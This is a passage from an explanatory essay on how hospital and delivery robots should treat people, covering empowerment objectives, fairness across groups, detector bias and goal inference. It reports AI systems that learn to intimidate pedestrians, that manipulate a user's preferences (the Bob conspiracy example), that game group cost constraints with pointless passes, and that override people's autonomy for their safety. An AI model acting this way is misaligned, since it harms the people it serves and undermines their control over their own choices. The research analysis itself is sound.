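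$$\log \frac{P(\text{later state} \mid \text{state, person's action})}{P(\text{later state} \mid \text{state})}$$

and receives this as its reward. If the woman with four rooms heads for the garden room and gets there, the ratio is 1 to ¼, and its logarithm is again 2 bits. The method is model-free, though the assistant has to observe the person's actions.

In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with Myers and colleagues' assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues. In another layout, where the cook and the assistant passed ingredients around a ring, the cook scored 8.4 with Myers and colleagues' assistant and 6.0 with the random one, a much smaller gain. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

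### Options nobody wants

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, a person's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well they achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes, among other things, that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. This doesn't hold in a hospital, where patients want to go to some places much more than others. A patient who can reach only two cupboards, a boiler room and an empty office has 2 bits of empowerment, while one who can reach only the garden and the day room has 1 bit, even though patients are more likely to want to go to the garden or the day room.

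The version that Myers and colleagues use has the opposite weakness because it measures how people actually behave instead of taking the maximum over everything they could do. If a resident always goes to the day room, her action never varies, so it carries no information and her empowerment is already zero. Locking every other door then doesn't lower her empowerment, even though she might want to go to the garden next spring.

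People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that can travel less freely after having a child, and warn that an assistant should not hinder such a choice. Similarly, a patient may ask a robot to shut her door. If an open door gives her more places to go, a robot that maximises her empowerment has a reason to leave it open. Her request affects the measure only if the robot lets it change what happens next, and even then it has no more authority than any other source of information.

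Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that comes closer to what people mean by power. For each goal g that someone might have, C_g is the discounted probability that they would achieve it if they wanted to, given realistic human mistakes. Their power in bits is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

If they are sure to achieve k goals, this is log₂ k, as before. But four goals that each have an even chance of success give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, less than the 1 bit for two certain goals.

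Because the measure allows for mistakes, it gives the robot a reason to check before acting. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once before it obeys. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask. These results come from small mathematical models, and the robot still doesn't know which of the possible goals the person has.

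A robot that empowers one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a user in small simulated rooms that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the 400 layouts tested, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than one that moved at random. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

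Inferring the user's goal did not solve the problem. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the bystander lost out in 96% of layouts with goal inference, compared with 27% with empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. They also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In layouts where the bystander had been losing out, this increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise, but the user achieved less. On a ward, this would mean slower deliveries for the nurse so that patients could move about freely.

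### Steering people

A robot can also change which option someone chooses without removing any of their options. The remedies for startle and obstruction both require simulated people who react to the robot, and a model-free learner can exploit those reactions. If simulated pedestrians step aside whenever the robot drives straight at them, it can learn to intimidate people without being programmed to, because doing so gets it to its goal sooner. The learning algorithm treats a pedestrian who gives way as part of the environment, like a door that opens when pushed.

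Some researchers design robots to influence people deliberately. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that edges into the next lane so that the driver there makes room. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots push people into situations where people's actions reveal their goals. A hospital robot could do the same by edging towards a doorway to see whether the man inside steps forward.

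Steering can change what people want as well as what they do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes hypothetical software that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer, after which he rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the software adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him scores −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. Software that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

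The same could happen with a robot and the nurses who meet it every day. Suppose an assertive robot loses 5 seconds on each of its first ten trips because the nurses don't step aside. They then get used to making way, and the robot saves 2 seconds on each later trip. It takes 25 of these trips to recover the 50 seconds it lost. A learner that scores each trip separately does not account for this gain, but one that adds up time over 100 trips finds a net saving of 130 seconds and learns to be assertive.

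Short horizons don't solve the problem in general, since a robot can gain within a single trip by making someone jump aside. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when people's preferences change, and find a flaw in each. Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, while using their final preferences leaves the system free to manipulate the person. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would like at least as much as the system doing nothing. In examples such as Bob's, the system can then only do nothing.

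How people judge the same numbers can depend on the situation they describe. Suppose a patient hates her walking exercises and values them at −100, then values them at +100 once a robot has coaxed her into the habit. Many people would call that good care. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be beneficial and that the mathematics alone may not identify when it is.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that influence is inevitable when robots and people interact, and often necessary. A car that never influenced other drivers might never merge. They also criticise the formalism of Carroll and colleagues for assuming that the way people change stays the same over time. In their experiments, people learned to avoid or ignore robots that used existing methods of influence. Their method adapts to these changes, and robots using it kept influencing people for longer over more than 25 repeated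 encounters with a drone or a simulated car. This makes the method better at steering people, but it also weakens one of the few defences they have against a robot's influence, which is learning to avoid or ignore it.

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. Sagheb and colleagues say a system influences a person if it changes the person's strategy in a way that increases the system's own reward. Neither definition depends on whether the person knows about the influence. Under the second, a robot that says "Could you let me through?" may influence a person just as one that fakes distress does, but only the request gives the person a reason they can weigh and reject.

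Even an openly social robot can make informed consent difficult. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk (2025) notes that robots' smiles and hesitations can trigger the instincts people have towards one another, and asks whether people can give informed consent to that. A hospital could at least find out whether a cue depends on hiding its purpose, by telling residents what the robot's drooping head is for and seeing whether they still mind.

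### Stopping someone for their own good

The case for overriding people is strongest when the alternative is a serious injury. Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether a robot should stop an older person who is about to walk into heavy traffic. Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that carers may limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. A broken hip, for example, may leave someone with far fewer choices a year later. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier focus groups in which older people and carers put autonomy first, except where safety was at risk.

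Empowerment can turn this argument into a calculation. Suppose locking the exit lowers a resident's empowerment by 1 bit every night, or 365 bits over a year. If the door stays unlocked, she has a probability p of a fall that year that lowers it by 2 bits a day for the next five years. The expected loss from leaving it unlocked is p × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3,650p bits, so locking her in preserves more expected empowerment whenever p is above 10%. But she may consider a 20% risk worth taking for her evenings in the garden, and the calculation doesn't include her view.

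Part of Sharkey and Sharkey's reply concerns whether people can trust the robot's judgement. A robot that can recognise danger in the road might also judge an old woman's cake to be dangerous and take it away. They describe a robot that gently restrains someone from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, and warn of a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". Using a robot or smart home to keep people indoors could amount to imprisonment without trial.

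It also matters whether the person understands the danger. A woman who hasn't seen an oncoming car doesn't want to be hit, so a robot that pulls her back helps her avoid that. But if another woman climbs a chair she knows is wobbly, she has weighed the risk herself, and a robot that holds her down overrides her decision. Both robots use force to prevent an injury, and logs of positions and forces could look much the same in both cases. To treat the two women differently, a robot would need information about what each had noticed and understood.

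There are often gentler options than force. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a smart home that other researchers built for a man with dementia. It turned off the cooker or the taps if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he went out anyway, it alerted the staff instead of locking him in. His sleep improved. The recording is harder to defend than the rest of the system, because he may have been confused enough to believe that his daughter was there.

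## Treating children, older people and disabled people unequally

The smart home suited one man with dementia because its designers built it around his habits. A robot in a corridor or on a pavement applies the same limits to everyone, and those limits can protect some people much less than others. The robot may fail to detect these people, its designers may have chosen the limits by testing other people, or training may hide the harm to them by averaging it across everyone.

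### People the robot does not detect

If a robot computes its cost signal from its own sensor data, the signal leaves out harm to anyone the robot hasn't detected. Detectors miss some groups of people far more often than others.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in images from a car's camera. Annotators labelled 20,115 pedestrians in street photographs as adults or children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Overall differences by gender (1.2 points) and skin tone (0.4 points) were small.

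More accurate detectors also missed children more often than adults. One of the two best missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. Li and colleagues suggest this is because children take up less of the image and detectors are worse at detecting small objects. In 2019, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* had already found that leading detectors did worse on children.

Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened the gap between adults and children. At night, the detectors missed 38% of adults and 63% of children on average. They missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33% of men and 37% of women at night, a difference that the overall figures don't show.

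These were photographs of streets, taken from cars. A hospital robot is usually much closer to people, and it may have a laser scanner as well as a camera. It also gets many chances to notice someone, but its misses aren't independent, since a child who is small and badly lit in one image is probably small and badly lit in the next. If they were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of missing a child in each image would miss her in ten images in a row less than once in 3,000 times.

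A robot can also detect a person but miss their mobility aid. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park, then trained seven detectors to distinguish nine kinds of pedestrian. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds everyone in a category and outlines them accurately without false alarms. The best detector overall scored 72% for people alone in a wheelchair, 44% for people without an aid and only 9% for cane users.

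The detectors often mistook cane users for people without an aid, perhaps because a cane is thin. A robot that made this mistake would probably still steer around a cane user, but it wouldn't give her any extra time or room its designer had intended for cane users. The volunteers were graduate students acting the part, and the camera was on a 4 m pole, so the scores for a low robot among real cane users could be quite different.

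Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. They compared poses, not ages or disabilities, but a blanket, walking frame or hospital bed can also hide someone's legs.

A wheelchair user is worse off if the robot mistakes her for furniture. If the penalties in the October 2026 reward depended on the robot's own perception, the penalty for hitting her would be a tenth of the penalty for hitting someone it recognised as a person, and there would be no penalty for passing very close to her.

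Missed detections can even make the worse-treated group look better treated. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 adults and 1,000 children, and the true harm averages 0.08 per adult and 0.10 per child, for totals of 80 and 100. If the log includes only people the robot detected, and it detected each group at the average rate that Li and colleagues found, the logged totals would be 61 for adults and 56 for children.

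A simulator avoids this error because it has everyone's exact position. But if the simulated detector misses everyone equally often, training gives the policy no incentive to be more cautious in places where children are easy to miss. The designer has to reproduce the real detector's errors, including which people it tends to miss.

### Limits set by testing other people

Even a robot that detects everyone needs limits on how fast and how close it may pass, and those limits depend on whom the researchers tested. The speed limits in *Expectable Motion Unit* came from tests on 29 people with an average age of 34, of whom 21 were men. They sat on a chair that put everyone's head at about the same height relative to the robot. This made the measurements easier to compare, but it removed differences in head height, which matter for children and wheelchair users because an arm that stops level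 with another person's chest may be level with their face.

The 70 people who rated robot runs for Trepella and colleagues were aged 20 to 60, with an average age of 31. The 16 people whose muscle activity Wu and colleagues recorded were all healthy adults. The filter that removed unusual raters from the SN26 data may have further narrowed the sample of raters.

Random recruitment wouldn't fix this with samples this small. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 29 people has a 23% chance of including nobody from that group (0.95²⁹). When it does include someone, it usually includes only one or two people, too few to set a limit for the group. Researchers have to recruit people from these groups deliberately.

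A 2025 reinforcement learning experiment by Evans, Leonetti and Brandão also gives direct evidence of the problem. The performance of a simulated assistive robot varied with the waist size of the person it was helping, according to *Robots, safety, and bias*, the publications list of the research group Civic and Responsible AI. One cause was that the robot had trained with some bodies more than others, which a designer can correct. Another was that some bodies made the task itself harder, so balanced training alone might not close the gap.

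The same robot behaviour can also affect people differently depending on how fast they move. Suppose a robot gives a pedestrian 1 second to cross a 1 m wide strip of floor. Someone walking at 1.25 m/s needs 0.8 seconds, but an older patient walking at 0.5 m/s needs 2 seconds. A child who starts running at 2 m/s covers 0.5 m in one of the robot's 0.25-second time steps, more than twice the usual distance threshold of 0.2 m.

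Differences in balance and reach can also make a robot more harmful to some people than to others. Most adults can easily step aside for a robot, but a frail person may fall while doing so. To use invented figures, if frail people fell after 2% of startles and others after 0.1%, a speed limit that let the robot startle both groups equally often would result in twenty times as many falls among frail people. A stop button at an adult's chest height is of little use to a small child, or to a wheelchair user who can't raise her arm.

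The samples are narrow partly because healthy adults can consent more easily. Researchers generally need a parent's permission to test a child, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to agree to a study. Robots used on wards and pavements still encounter children and people with dementia.

### What disabled people report

Interviews can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) recruited 17 legally blind people, aged 24 to 79, through the National Federation of the Blind and interviewed them about robot vacuums, delivery robots and drones. As bystanders, the participants found robots confusing and sometimes frightening. They worried that they might trip over a low robot, or that a moving one might break their cane or confuse their guide dog. They also worried about privacy, since people who can't see a robot's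 camera can't avoid it.

Current cost signals leave out most of this unequal treatment. A long cane may reach a metre ahead of its user, but a simulator that represents her as a disc 0.6 m across doesn't include it. A robot could cross 0.3 m in front of the disc and drive over the cane without any penalty. Adding a cane to the disc would be easy. A guide dog would be harder to add, because the simulator would have to model how the dog reacts to the robot and how its owner then moves.

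Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would make them compete for space on the pavement. They then interviewed eight roboticists, four from industry and four from universities, who said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. Finally, they held four workshops in which a disabled person and a roboticist designed a public robot together. Both groups wanted accessibility designed in from the start.

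Han and colleagues also recount how a delivery robot stopped on a kerb ramp and blocked a wheelchair user, herself a researcher, from getting off the road. After she described this on Twitter, the company briefly took the robot out of service, but other people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her. Her critics treated only contact as harm, and a collision cost likewise penalizes only contact. Mark Chaney faced similar hostility after his collision in West Hollywood.

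Neither study can show how often these harms occur. Only six of the 17 blind participants had experience with delivery robots, and Han and colleagues showed their participants videos and images of robots, so some answers are about imagined encounters. The interviews are more useful for deciding what to measure than for setting a limit.

### How an average hides a minority

Suppose that 95% of a robot's encounters have a cost of 0.02 each. The other 5% are with people who walk slowly, and those cost 0.4 each. The average is

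$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.019 + 0.020 = 0.039$$

This policy satisfies a CMDP limit of 0.05 per encounter, although slow walkers suffer twenty times as much harm per encounter as everyone else. They account for one encounter in twenty and more than half of the total harm.

A limit on average cost protects smaller groups less. If everyone else's cost averaged 0.02, the slow walkers' average cost could rise to 0.62 before the policy broke the limit. If slow walkers made up only 1% of encounters, it could rise to 3.02.

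Training may also concentrate harm on slow walkers because harming them saves the robot the most time. Suppose that cutting in front of anyone adds 0.4 to the harm cost, but saves two seconds with a fast walker and ten with a slow one. A learner with a limit on total harm cost gets the most reward by cutting in front of slow walkers first, even if it has no data on who is old or disabled.

To write a group constraint, let C be the cost of one encounter and g the group that the person belongs to. The constraint is

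$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,C \mid g\,] \le d \quad \text{for every group } g$$

With d = 0.05, the policy now fails because the slow walkers' average is 0.4. Standard CMDP software expects a total instead of an average for each group, but the constraint is easy to rewrite:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i \in g} (c_i - d)\Big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Here c_i is the cost of encounter i. In 100 encounters, the fast walkers' total is 95 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −2.85, which is within the limit. The slow walkers' total is 5 × (0.4 − 0.05) = 1.75, which exceeds it. The sum is −1.1, so the policy meets the ordinary limit.

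A robot can satisfy this constraint without treating anyone better. Each harmless encounter with a slow walker lowers the group's total by 0.05, so 35 pointless but harmless passes would offset the five harmful ones. The robot could also avoid slow walkers, which would spare them harm but leave them without deliveries. A hospital that limits harm therefore also needs to set a minimum level of service for each group.

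The designer must also choose the groups carefully. Suppose a robot meets 90 older people on foot and 90 younger wheelchair users, at a cost of 0.02 each, and ten older wheelchair users at a cost of 0.2 each. The average cost is 0.038 both for all older people and for all wheelchair users, so both groups are within a limit of 0.05, even though older wheelchair users bear four times that limit.

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) addresses this problem by treating training as a contest between a learner, which searches for a good policy, and a "regulator", which searches for the group that the policy serves worst, including groups that combine several characteristics. The regulator can find only groups defined by recorded characteristics, so it cannot identify older wheelchair users as a group if nobody records who uses a wheelchair.

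### Why one encounter cannot show inequality

Estimating whether a robot treats groups unequally requires comparing many encounters with each group. A cost of 0.4 for one encounter with a wheelchair user doesn't show unequal treatment, because encounters with everyone else may have the same cost, which would make the robot equally dangerous to all of them.

The group ceiling still works as a cost for each encounter because the designer fixes d in advance, so the software never has to compare people with one another. A limit on the gap between groups requires that comparison. Suppose an encounter with a child has a cost of 0.1, and children have averaged 0.02 so far. The encounter narrows the gap if adults have averaged 0.2 but widens it if they have averaged 0.01, so no fixed number for the encounter can be right in both cases.

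*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by holding one group's average fixed while optimising the policy for another, which turns the maximum gap into ordinary CMDP constraints. But it uses a separate policy for each group, so a robot would have to determine a person's group before selecting a policy.

Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, had the same difficulty with a simulated drone that searches Oxford for disaster victims. They wanted the age distribution of the people it found to match the city's. Whether flying over a student area helps depends on whom the drone has already found, so the objective is not Markov unless the state includes running totals by age.

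They also tried a shortcut that scores each small area by how far its age mix differs from the city's and adds up the scores. In a city that is half young and half old, a route through one entirely young district and one entirely old district of equal size would be perfectly balanced, but the shortcut would give both districts the worst possible score. In the Oxford simulation, using the shortcut made the age mix about twice as unequal as optimising the real objective did.

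### The same behaviour or the same burden

On one view of fairness, the robot should treat everyone alike, with the same speed, the same gap and the same chance to go first. On another, it should burden everyone equally, which may mean treating them differently. A robot that requires everyone to step off the kerb treats them alike, but stepping off is trivial for most pedestrians and impossible for a wheelchair user.

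The Oxford drone shows how a neutral rule can lead to unequal results. It starts in the city centre and searches where most people live, without considering age. Yet more than half of the people it finds are aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city, because students live in the centre and older people live further out. With a planner that also considered age, the share fell to between 17% and 22%. Among the routes this planner found, though, a fairer age mix meant finding fewer people.

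Brandão and colleagues translate several philosophical theories of fairness into objectives for a robot. Their drone distributes help, but the theories apply to harm as well. Suppose a designer can choose between three policies, again with slow walkers as 5% of encounters:

| Policy | Harm to others | Harm to slow walkers | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in front of slow walkers | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.039 | 0.38 |
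| Gives slow walkers more room | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.06 |
| Crowds everyone | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0 |

Minimising average harm favours cutting in, while strict equality would have the robot crowd everyone, even though giving slow walkers more room would leave both groups better off. The philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off favours the extra room, as does a ceiling of 0.1 for each group.

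Strict equality had a similar effect in the Oxford simulation, where Brandão and colleagues' drone found fewer men and fewer women when it had to find equal numbers of each than when it had to match the city's own proportions. A ceiling for each group is therefore usually safer than a limit on the gap between groups, because making one group worse off never helps another meet its ceiling.

For falls and blocked paths, equal burden seems a better standard than identical behaviour, because the limit is meant to prevent harm and identical behaviour doesn't protect everyone equally. Hospitals already treat patients differently according to need. Brandão and colleagues suggest that a hospital robot could give higher-priority patients a set multiple of the service others get, while giving men and women equal attention.

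The case for equal behaviour is stronger when the robot has to guess who someone is. Civic and Responsible AI also lists a 2026 study, by Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, of AI models that decide whether a self-driving car should yield. The models' decisions could change with their guesses about a pedestrian's age, disability, ethnicity or religion. It is easy to justify yielding longer to someone who walks slowly, but hard to justify yielding less to someone because of their apparent religion. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) similarly accepts differences in how a robot treats people only if there are fair reasons for them.

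Hiding group membership from the robot doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) notes that earlier research found this approach largely ineffective. The policy in the example above never received anyone's age, but it singled out slow walkers by their speed, which it needs as an input to avoid hitting them.

### Labels that are wrong, intrusive or too rare

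Applying a group constraint requires knowing who belongs to which group, and software that estimates group membership can be badly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a camera system that estimates people's ages. On a test set of faces, its average error for children was 4.6 years, enough to classify a ten-year-old as a teenager. Brightening the image lowered its estimates by 0.8 to 1.8 years. The paper says investigators should never use such an estimate as evidence of age.

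Wrong labels can hide the inequality that they are meant to reveal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people use a cane, and that software recognises 30 of them but also labels 5% of the other 950, or about 48 people, as cane users. Only 39% of the people in the labelled group really use a cane. If the true cost is 0.09 for cane users and 0.02 for everyone else, the labelled group's average is

$$0.39 \times 0.09 + 0.61 \times 0.02 \approx 0.047$$

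which passes a limit of 0.05, although the true cost for cane users is almost twice the limit.

Correct labels can be intrusive, because they may record a disability or an illness. The robot's behaviour can also reveal them. If it slows down only for people with dementia, anyone in the corridor can tell who has dementia. Brandão and colleagues raise the same concern about routes, which ideally shouldn't reveal the characteristics of the people along them.

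Even a correct label, such as "manual wheelchair user", may be too coarse. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses answers from 135 people with mobility aids, who looked at photographs of pavement barriers and said whether they could get past. At least 80% of the users of an aid gave the same answer in only 36 of the 260 combinations of photograph and type of aid. A constraint that protects the average manual wheelchair user could still leave many others stuck.

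Datasets also contain few examples of small groups. The photographs that Li and colleagues used include 19,524 labelled adults but only 591 children. For one detector with a miss rate of 44%, a sample of 591 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The dataset of night photographs includes only 68 children, which raises the margin to more than 11 points. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) introduces a test set with 467 photographs of wheelchairs, although wheelchairs vary widely in appearance.

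Data on small groups is just as scarce on the ward. Suppose the cost of an encounter with someone in a small group has a standard deviation of 0.4. After 400 encounters, 20 of them with that group, the standard error of the group's average cost is 0.4/√20 ≈ 0.09, so the hospital can't tell an average of 0.05 from one of 0.15. To reduce the error to 0.01, it would need 1,600 encounters with the group, or 32,000 in total, and by then the robot may have been harming the group for months.

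### Margins wide enough for everyone

Some of these objections apply only if the robot has to label people while it works. In a simulator, the designer assigns the groups, so the labels are correct and nobody loses privacy. The designer can also make half of the simulated encounters involve wheelchair users, whatever their share on the ward. For tests on a real robot, volunteers can say which group they belong to. The robot itself never receives these labels. However, if the simulator models wheelchair users' movements inaccurately, its results can be precise but wrong about real wheelchair users.

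A designer can also limit the average cost of the worst 5% of encounters, whoever they involve. In the example with slow walkers, that average is 0.4, so the policy fails without anyone having to label people. But this limit can miss a group whose encounters are all moderately bad if a few encounters with other people are worse.

The simplest solution is for the robot to pass everyone as carefully as it should pass a frail person, so that it doesn't need to know who is frail. Suppose this means slowing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s for 4 m around each person, which adds four seconds. A hospital robot that meets 100 people a day would lose less than seven minutes, a small delay for not having to guess anyone's age or health. A delivery robot that meets 2,000 people a day would lose more than two hours, and its operator would be much more tempted to have it label people as frail or not.

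Wide margins work only if more caution is better for everyone. In the 2 m hospital corridor, the 0.5 m robot can't leave a 0.9 m gap beside a 0.7 m wheelchair, because the robot, gap and wheelchair together need 2.1 m. The robot has to wait somewhere else, but not in a doorway. People's needs can also conflict. A blind visitor may need to hear the robot to avoid it, while a patient asleep in the next room needs it to be quiet.

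People could tell the robot what they need, for example by carrying a tag that signals it to make a sound or leave more room. The request needn't reveal a diagnosis, and two people with the same kind of wheelchair could ask for different things. But a small child or someone with dementia may not be able to choose a setting, and a passer-by may not know that the tags exist, so the robot's default behaviour still has to be safe for them.

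## What a model of human goals adds, and how it fails

A robot that keeps well away from everyone still has to decide what to do when it reaches a door at the same time as someone else. Suppose the hospital delivery robot stops a metre short of a ward door and waits ten seconds while a person walks up. Whether that is considerate depends on what the person wants.

Suppose three people approach a door at the same speed along the same line, and each time a robot waits in the corner beside it. The robot's log of positions is the same in all three cases, but its waiting affects each person differently. A nurse with her hands full wants to go through the door, so the robot helps her by waiting. A visitor wants to take a private phone call in the corner, so the robot is in his way. A patient recovering from a hip operation wants to go through the door, but he also wants to stop being treated as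 an invalid. He takes the robot's waiting as an insult because it had plenty of time to go first.

A movement model predicts where someone will be over the next few seconds. This prediction is enough to avoid a collision, but it is the same for all three people. A model of destinations can distinguish the visitor from the nurse and the patient. The nurse and the patient are going to the same place, so the robot needs a model of what people value to distinguish between them. A goal model represents where people want to go, what they value, or both.

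Roboticists often use "intention" to mean movement alone. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026) use pedestrians' posture to estimate where they are about to move. A robot could use this to detect that the visitor is turning towards the corner, but not that his call is private. Ratings from people can also be ambiguous. Diehl and colleagues left out data on how surprising people found a robot because surprise can be good or bad depending on the context.

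### Reading goals from movement

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. A common version assumes that people usually choose the path that costs them least, but sometimes make mistakes. If C_θ(τ) is what a path τ costs a person with goal θ, then

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{-C_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{-C_\theta(\tau')}}, \qquad P(\theta \mid \tau) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

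The left-hand formula gives the chance of each path for a known goal. The right-hand one, Bayes' rule, turns an observed path into a probability for each goal.

Each second, the man standing inside the ward doorway either steps towards the door or stands still. Of the people who stand there, 30% want to leave and the rest are waiting for a nurse. Standing still wastes a second if he wants to leave, and stepping forward wastes one if he is waiting for a nurse. Under the formula, he makes the wasteful choice 27% of the time. One step towards the door therefore raises the probability that he wants to leave from 30% to 54%, and another raises it to 76%.

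Now suppose the robot is parked in the doorway. The man stands still because he can't get past, but a model that ignores the robot treats his standing still as a choice. Its estimate of the probability that he wants to leave falls to 14% after one second, 5% after two and 2% after three, which strengthens the case for leaving the robot where it is.

The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a wrong assumption about how the man behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot learns from a person's action depends on their whole policy, meaning what they would have done in every other case. If the model includes the blocked door, the man loses nothing by standing still under either goal, so the estimate stays at 30%.

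Even perfect observation of a person's behaviour can leave their goal uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a patient who takes the long way round every day may want the exercise, or she may be avoiding the robot.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with inferring a person's reward and giving it to the robot as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee shouldn't learn to get coffee for itself. It also shouldn't assume that people ignore it, because they explain and demonstrate things to it.

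Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who share one reward. The human knows the reward's parameters θ, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where a^H and a^R are the human's and the robot's actions.

One of their examples shows why a person might act inefficiently on purpose. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The nurse in the corridor might likewise drift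 towards the ward door early to show the robot where she is going.

In the best solution, the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed to solve these games by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

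An assistance game suits a robot whose job is to help one person. The delivery robot works for a patient at the other end of the corridor, so it shouldn't abandon its errand to maximise the nurse's reward. It needs a way to continue without making her much worse off.

### Courtesy, in seconds

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy cost to the robot's own cost:

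$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big)$$

C_H is the cost of the trip to the person, given what the robot does. C_H^alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The robot gets no bonus for leaving someone better off than in the alternative.

Sun and colleagues try three alternatives: the robot isn't there, the robot does everything it can to help, or the robot carries on as it was. Suppose the nurse and the robot meet at the ward door. She would need 8 seconds to reach her patient with no robot around, 6 if a robot opened the door for her, and 12 if the robot carried on and went first. With λ = 3 and invented delays for the robot, the total costs are:

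| What the robot does | Nurse's time | Robot's delay | Total if the alternative is no robot | Total if it is a helpful robot | Total if it is a robot that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | 12 s | 0 s | 12 | 18 | **0** |
| Lets her go first | 8 s | 5 s | **5** | 11 | 5 |
| Opens the door for her | 6 s | 9 s | 9 | **9** | 9 |

Each alternative leads to a different choice (in bold), even though the nurse's goal and the value of her time stay the same. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when a simulated car met a driver turning right. The car went first when the alternative was to carry on, and gave way with the other two alternatives.

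Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They fitted one cost function with courtesy and one without to 100 real lane changes, then used each to predict 53 others. The predictions with courtesy were closer to what the drivers did. This is evidence that drivers make room for one another, but it doesn't show how much room a robot should make, and Sun and colleagues say λ, the weight on courtesy, is hard to set.

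The formula also protects only one person. In one simulation, the courteous car backed up to block a third car so that the human driver could get past. A hospital robot with the same cost might hold up a patient to save the nurse a few seconds.

### Worse than what?

The courtesy cost is one way of measuring harm against what would otherwise have happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a general definition. If the robot takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm compared with a default action ā is

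$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\big)$$

Here U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the probability is the chance that the default action would have led to y\*, given what actually happened.

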